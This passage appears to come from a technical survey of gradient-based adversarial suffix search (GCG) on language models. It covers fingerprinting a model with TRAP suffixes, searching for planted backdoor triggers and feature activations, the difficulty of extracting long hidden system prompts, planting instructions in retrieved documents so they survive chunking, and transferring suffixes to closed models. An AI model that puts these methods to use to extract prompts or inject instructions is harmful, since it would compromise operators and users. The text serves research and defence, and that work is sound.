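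A suffix meant to identify one model should not transfer to others. Gubri and colleagues ran 1,500 steps, three times the usual number, to fit the suffix closely to one model. They also barred digits and 445 number-related words, because some suffixes otherwise spelled out the answer, which other models could then repeat. For four-digit numbers on Llama-2-7B-Chat, this filter cut the share of false matches from 3.82 to 0.13 per cent.

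In the main test, they tried 100 suffixes ten times each.

| Digits in the number | Llama-2-7B-Chat gives the number | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 0.001% |

The false-match rate for five digits is the chance of guessing the number. Even Llama-2-13B-Chat, trained on the same data, never gave the 7B model's number. A company could strengthen the evidence by asking more than one question. If the results of two four-digit suffixes were independent, both would identify the right model about 91 per cent of the time, and both would wrongly match another model about four times in a million.

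An application's operator could still avoid detection, for instance with a perplexity filter. Some system prompts also made the suffixes much less reliable, though nobody had designed them to do so.

### Backdoor triggers and internal features

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone planted during training and that a secret string, the trigger, switches on. If an investigator suspects what the behaviour is, GCG can search for a string that produces it across many requests. This search can be difficult because the loss may hardly change until most of the trigger is in place. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 3 × 10¹³ possible three-token triggers. At most 96,000 tests would find the right one if each correct token lowered the loss by itself, but the gradient would give no guidance if only the complete trigger had any effect.

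Success is also ambiguous, because GCG can force unusual outputs from models that have no backdoor. An investigator should therefore run the same search on a clean model of the same kind. A string that works unusually well only on the suspect model is better evidence of a backdoor, though it may still differ from the trigger the attacker planted.

A search for text that activates an internal feature needs no target string. If f(s) is the feature's activation on text s, the loss is −f(s). Cardoso and colleagues used GCG this way when testing its token ranking. The activation measures exactly how well the search did, but it doesn't show what the feature represents. A random-looking string might activate a feature that normally responds to recipes, so researchers also need readable examples.

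### Where the search fits worse

A long exact output, such as a hidden prompt of 200 tokens, is a much harder target than a refusal, where the search needs to force only a short opening and the model supplies the rest. If the model copies each token with a probability of 0.99, it reproduces all 200 only 13 per cent of the time, although an attacker may learn enough from part of the prompt. The same problem appears on a small scale in TRAP, where success fell by 18 percentage points when the target went from four digits to five. Memorised quotations are easier because the first few words make the rest very likely.

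Attackers can also plant instructions in documents that a model retrieves. A chatbot receives a suffix as the user typed it, but retrieval systems usually split documents into chunks first, which can cut an instruction in two. Pasquini and colleagues designed their strings to survive this, and about 80 per cent of the planted instructions reached the model intact with chunks of 500 characters. If the model then follows 91 per cent of those, the attack succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. Smaller chunks split more of the instructions.

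When a model can be reached only through an interface, the attacker has to search on another model and hope the result transfers. Speedbump-P suffixes kept only 12 to 43 per cent of their effect when Jones and colleagues moved them between the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna. They transferred better when the large model stayed the same and only the drafter changed. Pasquini and colleagues left the search on closed models to future work.

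Lack of access to a model's weights matters less for some protective uses. A company that wants to identify its own model already has the weights, but an outsider testing a closed model for memorised text would need the developer's cooperation.
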